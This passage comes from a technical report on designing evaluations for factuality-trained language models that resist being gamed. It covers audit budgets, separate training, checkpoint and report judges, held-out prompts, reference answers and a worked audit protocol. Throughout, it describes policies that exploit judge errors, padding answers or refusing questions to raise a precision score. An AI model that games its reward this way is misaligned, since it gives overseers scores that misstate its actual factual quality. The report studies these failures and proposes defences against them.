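Acceptances can also realistically become less reliable. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that stronger judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent.

Settling the question for a model like Chen and colleagues' would not be expensive. At the audit's error rates, people would need to check about 750 of the trained model's claims to get a margin of error of 3 points from human judgments alone. Combining those judgments with VeriScore's scores at the best weight would cut the number to about 390. Drawing a larger share of the sample from the claims VeriScore rejected, where its errors are concentrated, would cut it further to about 310.

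If researchers checked 300 claims from the base model and 300 from the trained one, each from a different answer and with extra weight on rejected claims, the margin of error on the gain would be about 5 points. That is small enough to distinguish a 23-point gain from a 14-point gain, and a 14-point gain from none. At eight minutes per claim, including preparation, the work would take 80 hours and cost $1,600. Having two people label every claim would raise the cost to $3,200.

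## Designing evaluations that resist being gamed

A team that can afford a few hundred human judgments has to decide what to use them for and which failures it can catch with less expensive checks. The steps below are in the order a team would take them. Each addresses a failure in the earlier cases, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

| Step | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim before training | Picking whichever measure looks best afterwards | A badly chosen measure | An afternoon |
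| Use different judges for training, choosing a checkpoint and reporting | Gains that depend on one judge's errors | Errors that all the judges share | Fees for two more judges |
| Keep some prompts and criteria out of training | Memorized questions, answers written to a checklist | Answers adapted to that general kind of test | Expert time to write them |
| Report relevance, claim counts and refusals beside precision | Padding, one-fact answers, refusals | False claims that the judge accepts | Very little |
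| Have people audit the trained model's answers without seeing automatic labels | Judge errors that grew during training | Errors that people share with the judge, rare failures | About $1,600 or more |
| Repeat when the model, judge or questions change | Validation that no longer applies | Slow changes between rounds | Another audit |

### Write the claim first

"The model became more factual" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the starting model, the kind of question, the measure, the evidence that counts as support, and the qualities that must not get worse. Switching only the source of evidence changed Amatya and colleagues' ranking, so a team that chooses its evidence after seeing the results can always report the better result.

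Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, avoided this problem by saving their grading criteria in a code repository before they collected any data. This takes little effort and leaves a dated record, but it does not fix a bad measure. If Chen and colleagues had set higher precision and more supported claims as their only criteria in advance, their model would have met them even though it padded its answers.

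### Use three judges

The training judge has to use little compute, but the checkpoint judge, which helps decide when to stop training, can use far more because it scores only occasional samples. Yang and colleagues needed their checkpoint judge only about 30 times in a 600-step run. The training reward would have been a poor substitute because it averaged 98 percent late in the medical run, which left almost no room for it to show a change.

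Choosing the checkpoint with the best score is a form of best-of-n sampling. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Real checkpoints share some of their error because they answer the same prompts, so the inflation is usually smaller. The team should still not report the winning score, but should freeze the model and then run a separate report judge once on new prompts.

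The judges should use different methods as well as models from different companies. If VeriScore supplies the reward, an agent that reads whole documents is a better check than VeriScore running on another company's model. Before training, the team can run all three judges on a few hundred human-labeled claims and count the false claims that all three accept. A policy can exploit those errors without lowering its score from any judge, so the team still needs the human audit.

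### Keep prompts and criteria out of training

Holding out a random tenth of the prompts for testing is often not enough. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that the original SimpleQA had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. They kept only one question per source page, which removed 1,231 of the 4,326 questions, and then removed others with similar wording. A team can do the same when it separates test prompts from training prompts.

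Holding out criteria hides particular requirements from developers, but they may still know what kind of requirement to expect. Dietz and colleagues compared Crucible, which they built with the evaluation's measures in mind, with GINGER, a similar system built for another competition. Crucible scored 16 to 100 percent higher, depending on the measure. The systems differ in other ways, so familiarity with the test explains only part of the gap. Holding out a whole type of test gives more protection. If the reward is a checklist, for example, the evaluation can use pairwise comparisons.

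According to the University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a checklist is an effective safeguard only if people write it. The article calls models "very reliable" at matching answers to such a list. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments showed that this is too optimistic for a policy trained against the judge, so people also need to check some of the matches.

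### How much a human-written answer helps a judge

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges with and without reference answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full solutions. Each took about an hour, including checks. One was about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and the researchers corrected the 15 that were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

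Six models answered all 200 questions, and annotators labeled each of the 1,200 answers three times. The researchers left out the 14 percent of answers without a clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. In one test, each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The judge had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference.

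The table shows agreement with people, measured by κ. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had not.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
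| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges were unreliable on questions they could not answer, and using their own answers as references did not help. A human-written reference restored most of the agreement. When judges graded single answers, the small Qwen model with human references reached a κ of 0.63, while GPT-4o without them reached 0.47. These judges are old, and newer ones could answer more of the questions. But teams that test the best models need questions those models find hard, and the judges usually find them hard too.

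The design makes the references look somewhat better than they are. The annotators saw the same references and had to grade as if these were correct, even if they noticed an error. A judge that followed a wrong human reference would therefore have been counted as agreeing with the annotators. The experiment shows that judges can apply a correct reference, but people still have to check that the reference is correct.

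People do not necessarily have to write the reference answers. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached a κ of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's human-verified answers as references, and 0.69 with human-written ones. κ fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to include mistakes, so a wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that verifying model-written answers is sufficient, but warn that judges favor their own answers more when they also supply the reference.

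Human authorship makes a checklist harder to predict. This matters because a policy that can predict the checklist for a medical answer can mention every item and still give bad advice. It matters less for a single reference answer, such as the one to the lease question, because predicting that answer amounts to solving the problem.

### Short questions with verified answers

With short factual questions, people can verify each answer once, and a model then only has to decide whether a response matches it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,104 such questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using web search, and the researchers kept questions that five open models had all failed to answer without search. Three people then checked every question and answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the responses, but replacing it with a panel of models from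 three companies left the ranking unchanged.

Such a benchmark removes most human grading, but people still have to maintain the answers and check the grader on borderline cases. Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left after removing duplicates and rebalancing the topics, then dropped another 145 because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They also had the grader mark each response ten times to find inconsistent grades. The grader had trouble with soft refusals, extra information and near misses, such as an answer of 180 stars per hour when the reference answer was 200. Specifying acceptable ranges for numbers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 with no change to the model.

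The best models have not saturated these benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, at 68 percent. On the benchmark's main index, which penalizes wrong guesses, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. The top index score in September 2026 was 44, from GPT-6 Astra.

How a benchmark treats refusals can change what it measures. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which documents the research organization's own runs of the benchmark, records that Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent. On August 27, 2026, Epoch began telling models to give their best guess because wrong answers carried no penalty. The average refusal rate fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent, and Epoch retired the old scores. The new scores are better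 for comparing knowledge, but they no longer show whether a model declines questions it would get wrong. A factuality team should test models both with and without the instruction to guess. If training raises a model's accuracy on the questions it answers when allowed to decline, but not when it is told to guess, the model has become more cautious without gaining knowledge.

Public questions can also end up in training data. Epoch suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

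These benchmarks do not measure most of what makes a long answer good. They cannot detect padding, missing context or unhelpful answers. Cheng and colleagues' image benchmark comes closer to testing long answers. People list the essential facts for each question, and a judge checks whether the answer covers them and whether it contradicts known facts. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it called the artist's black signature white.

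On that benchmark, the judge was right 91 percent of the time when it found no contradiction, but only 63 percent when it reported one. An answer key therefore replaces less human work as answers get longer.

### Numbers to report beside precision

Cheng and colleagues' results show that a single figure can be misleading. On the short questions, GPT-5 mini was right on 50 percent of those it attempted and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 32 percent. But GPT-5 mini declined 68 percent of the questions and Gemini only 5 percent, so GPT-5 mini got 16 percent of the whole set right and Gemini 31 percent. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1 percent. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and refusals combined, so a model can score well by refusing nearly everything.

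For long answers, a report should give the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, the share of supported claims that address the question, the refusal rate, the share of answers without claims, and the win rate. A claim-based metric already produces most of these numbers. Measuring relevance requires an extra judge, and people should check some of the claims that judge removes as irrelevant, because Amatya and colleagues' filter was least reliable on the claims it removed.

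### Audit blind, then repeat

Auditors should see the claim, its context and the sources, but not the judge's label or the model's name. The University of New Hampshire article warns against simply approving a model's output, and suggests that people take the first step before a model extends their work. Hiding the labels has no drawback, even though an agent's wrong verdicts only occasionally misled the specialists in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

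A few hundred labels cannot rule out rare failures. If auditors find no dangerous advice in 300 randomly chosen answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent (the usual 95 percent upper bound is 3/n). A team worried about a particular serious failure needs to search for it separately.

The audit applies only to the models whose answers people checked. Krumdick and colleagues can reuse their reference answers indefinitely, but each additional model would require 600 new labels, three for each of its 200 answers. They chose varied models over recent ones partly because of this labeling work. A team should repeat the audit after further training, a new judge version, a different search engine or a clear change in what users ask.

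### Published safeguards, secret questions and small budgets

Developers can train against any published judge, prompt or checklist, but not on questions that nobody has written yet. A team can therefore publish its whole procedure if it uses new questions each time. Even with new questions, a policy can still learn what human raters tend to overlook.

Secrecy makes results harder to reproduce. Dietz and colleagues recommend platforms that run evaluations without revealing the test material, such as TIRA, which the organizers of TREC's Auto-Judge track use. Kaggle runs the FACTS evaluations in a similar way and keeps about half of the questions private. Outsiders then have to trust the operator, and Google owns Kaggle and also developed Gemini 3 Pro, which led the published ranking. The main results also average the public and private halves, so readers can't see from them whether any model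 did better on the public questions.

A team with its own private questions can publish a cryptographic hash of them before training, which does not reveal the questions. After the team replaces the set, it can release the old one, and others can use the hash to confirm that the team did not change it.

Cost seriously constrains small teams, and better prompting only partly removes that constraint. Lail and Markham, who work at Composo AI, tested how well judges picked the best of four answers on 1,753 problems. Averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 raised its accuracy from 72 to 82 percent. Much of that gain may come from a drop in ties, which counted as errors and fell from 20 to 5 percent. Telling the judge to focus on factual correctness made no significant difference on the factuality problems.

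A small team can instead draw a more modest conclusion. If one person checks 100 claims from each model at eight minutes per claim, the work takes about 27 hours and costs about $530 at $20 an hour. The margin of error on the gain is roughly 9 points, which is small enough to establish a large improvement but not a small one.

### A worked protocol for a factuality-trained assistant

Suppose a team trains an 8-billion-parameter assistant with VeriScore and a relevance bonus, much as Chen and colleagues did. The team wants to say that the assistant's answers to open-ended questions contain a larger share of supported claims than the starting model's, and that people find them about as helpful. The sample sizes and thresholds below are reasonable for this example, but they are not established standards.

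| Role | Judge or raters | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Training | VeriScore with an open model | Training prompts |
| Choosing a checkpoint | A search agent that reads whole documents | 200 separate prompts, every 100 steps |
| Reporting | A different search-based checker, with another developer's model and another search engine | 1,000 new prompts, once |
| Factual audit | Two fact-checkers per claim, and a third where they disagree | 300 claims from each model |
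| Helpfulness audit | Two raters per comparison | 300 pairs of answers |

1. Before training, the team records the claim and the rules below, and publishes a hash of the 1,000 test prompts.
2. It trains the assistant, picks a checkpoint and freezes it.
3. Both models answer the test prompts. The report judge labels every claim, and the team counts claims, refusals and irrelevant material.
4. For each model, the team draws 150 claims that the report judge accepted and 150 that it rejected, with at most one claim per answer. It shuffles all 600 and removes the labels. The fact-checkers can search freely and open any source.
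5. Other raters compare whole answers from the two models in random order, without knowing which model wrote which.

At eight minutes per claim and nine per comparison, the human work takes about 270 hours. That would cost about $5,400 at $20 an hour, or about $27,000 with specialists at $100 an hour. These estimates assume that the fact-checkers disagree on 22 percent of claims, as Amatya and colleagues' annotators did.

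The team estimates each model's precision as

(share accepted × share of accepted claims that people confirm) + (share rejected × share of rejected claims that people find supported).

The gain is the difference between the two models' estimates. The team then applies these rules:

- If the 95 percent interval for the human-measured gain includes zero, the team withdraws the claim, however large the judge's gain is.
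- If the interval is entirely above zero but does not contain the judge's gain, the team withdraws the judge's figure and reports the human one.
- If the interval is entirely above zero and contains the judge's gain, the team can report both figures.
- If people prefer the trained assistant in fewer than about 46 percent of comparisons, the team withdraws the helpfulness part of the claim. With 300 pairs, a lower result would leave open a true win rate below 40 percent.

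Suppose the report judge accepts 50 percent of claims before training and 70 percent after, a gain of 20 points. Before training, people confirm 96 percent of the accepted claims and find support for 30 percent of the rejected ones, so the estimated precision is 63 percent. The table shows what happens if only the share of accepted claims that people confirm changes.

| Accepted claims that people confirm after training (%) | Human-measured gain (points) | Decision |
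|---|---|---|
| 96 | 13 ± 5 | Report 13 instead of 20 |
| 90 | 9 ± 6 | Report 9 instead of 20 |
| 80 | 2 ± 6 | Withdraw the claim |

The judge's figure disagrees with the human measurement even in the first row, because many of the claims the judge rejected before training were supported. If people had found support for only 5 percent of the rejected claims both before and after training, the human-measured gain would be 18 ± 3 points, which is consistent with the judge's 20.

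If the claim fails and the team retrains the assistant, the team needs new prompts and a new audit. It should also report how many audits it has run. A version with no real gain has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing the factual test by luck, but if the team audits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 22 percent.
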